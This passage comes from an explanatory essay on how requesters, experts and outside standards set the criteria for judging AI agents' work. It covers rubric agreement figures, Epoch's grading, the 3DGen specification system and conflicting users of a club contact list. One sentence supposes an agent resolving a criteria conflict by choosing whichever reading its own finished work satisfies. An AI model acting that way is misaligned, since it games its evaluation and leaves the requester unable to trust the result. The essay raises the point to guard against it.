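The criteria were fixed before the evaluated agents started, but they didn't require a particular answer. In a task about renting a studio, an agent could recommend any one to three properties as long as its costs were right and the listings supported its claims. Only 32.3% of all runs met the full standard. The two best combinations of agent software and model each met it on 54.55% of tasks.

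Two people scoring the same work with the finished criteria reached a kappa of 0.642, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The judge model agreed with them about as well (0.628). These figures measure how consistently the criteria are applied, but because the curators worked towards consensus, the study doesn't show whether three other curators would have thought of the cold weather. The requester should still see the list, because an unstated requirement can be wrong for a particular person. Someone who grew up in Minnesota, for example, may not need advice about its winters.

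Experts can also be the people who request the work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Epoch grades models on these tasks by the standards it applies to its own employees, which takes more work than most benchmarks do. In October 2026, the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average.

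Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026) reported that none of six models met the employee standard, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities. A high place on the index therefore didn't mean that a model's work was good enough for the organisation that needed it. The grades reflect what one organisation expects, and another employer might set a different standard.

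Experts make mistakes too. Lahiri describes automated tests of formal specifications that caught five problems human reviewers had missed. People had mislabelled three specifications, and copying errors had made two others inconsistent. Experts' criteria therefore need to be tested on both good and bad work, just as anyone else's do.

### Outside standards and users who disagree

Sometimes neither the requester nor the agent should be free to choose the criterion. Two computers can exchange data only if both follow the same format, so the internet's standards documents define these shared formats. Lahiri describes 3DGen, a system in which several agents translate the prose of these documents into formal specifications. Other software then turns each specification into a program that provably follows it. 3DGen has produced programs that read 20 standard formats.

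This arrangement separates deciding what is correct from writing it down precisely. The proof covers only the step from specification to program. An agent could still misread the prose, so 3DGen generates test cases to help refine the translation.

An outside body doesn't need any particular job to pass, but it also doesn't know what the job is for. A standard for contact data could specify the format of birth dates, but not whether a club needs its members' emergency numbers.

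Even people who share a system may want different things from it. Harman, O'Hearn and Sengupta (2025), in *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing*, describe tests at Meta that simulate whole communities of users. They point out that one user's test oracle may contradict another's.

The contact list could cause this kind of conflict. The secretary, who phones people in emergencies, needs a separate record for each person. The club's treasurer, who posts one newsletter to each household, might want a married couple merged into one record. If both answered TiCoder's question about whether the couple's two records should stay, the secretary would say yes and the treasurer would say no. The secretary's answer would remove every program that merges the couple, and the treasurer's would remove every program that doesn't, leaving none.

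That result is useful because it reveals a conflict that a majority vote would hide. The club may find a criterion that suits both people, such as separate records with a shared household number. If it can't, someone with authority over the list has to decide whose need comes first. The agent shouldn't decide, because it could pick whichever reading its finished work satisfies. Recording whose need each criterion serves would make later disputes easier to settle.

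### Dividing the work

How much effort a criterion deserves depends on the harm that a wrong result could do and on how easily someone can check the result without repeating the task. The table suggests a division on that basis:

| Stakes | Result is easy to check | Result is hard to check |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The agent drafts criteria before it starts, and the requester reads them | The requester answers a few questions about examples, and a different model looks for missing cases |
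| High | The requester or an expert sets the criteria, and someone tries them on good and bad work | Experts list unstated requirements, the requester approves them, and a person independent of the agent inspects the results |

Where an outside standard already applies, it should set the minimum in all four cases. The evidence for the separate parts of this proposal varies in strength:

| Part of the proposal | What supports it |
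|---|---|
| The requester judges examples | A controlled study with 15 programmers and short functions |
| The author hasn't seen the finished work | Experiments in which models wrote better tests without seeing faulty code |
| The second agent uses a different model | Measurements of code failures, though not of missing criteria |
| Experts list unstated requirements | Maintainers' criteria that all 23 agents missed, though nobody measured whether using such criteria led to better work |
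| Someone tries the criteria on good and bad work | Faults that such trials have exposed in existing criteria |
| Outside standards set the minimum | Reasoning, with network formats as a working example |
| Effort depends on stakes and ease of checking | Reasoning alone |

A requester can also move a task to a different part of the first table. If the secretary deletes the original contact list after the merge, a contact left out of the merged list may be lost for good. Keeping a copy takes almost no effort and makes most errors reversible, so the secretary can rely on simpler criteria. The copy also makes the result easier to check, because anyone can look up a sample of the original names in the finished list.
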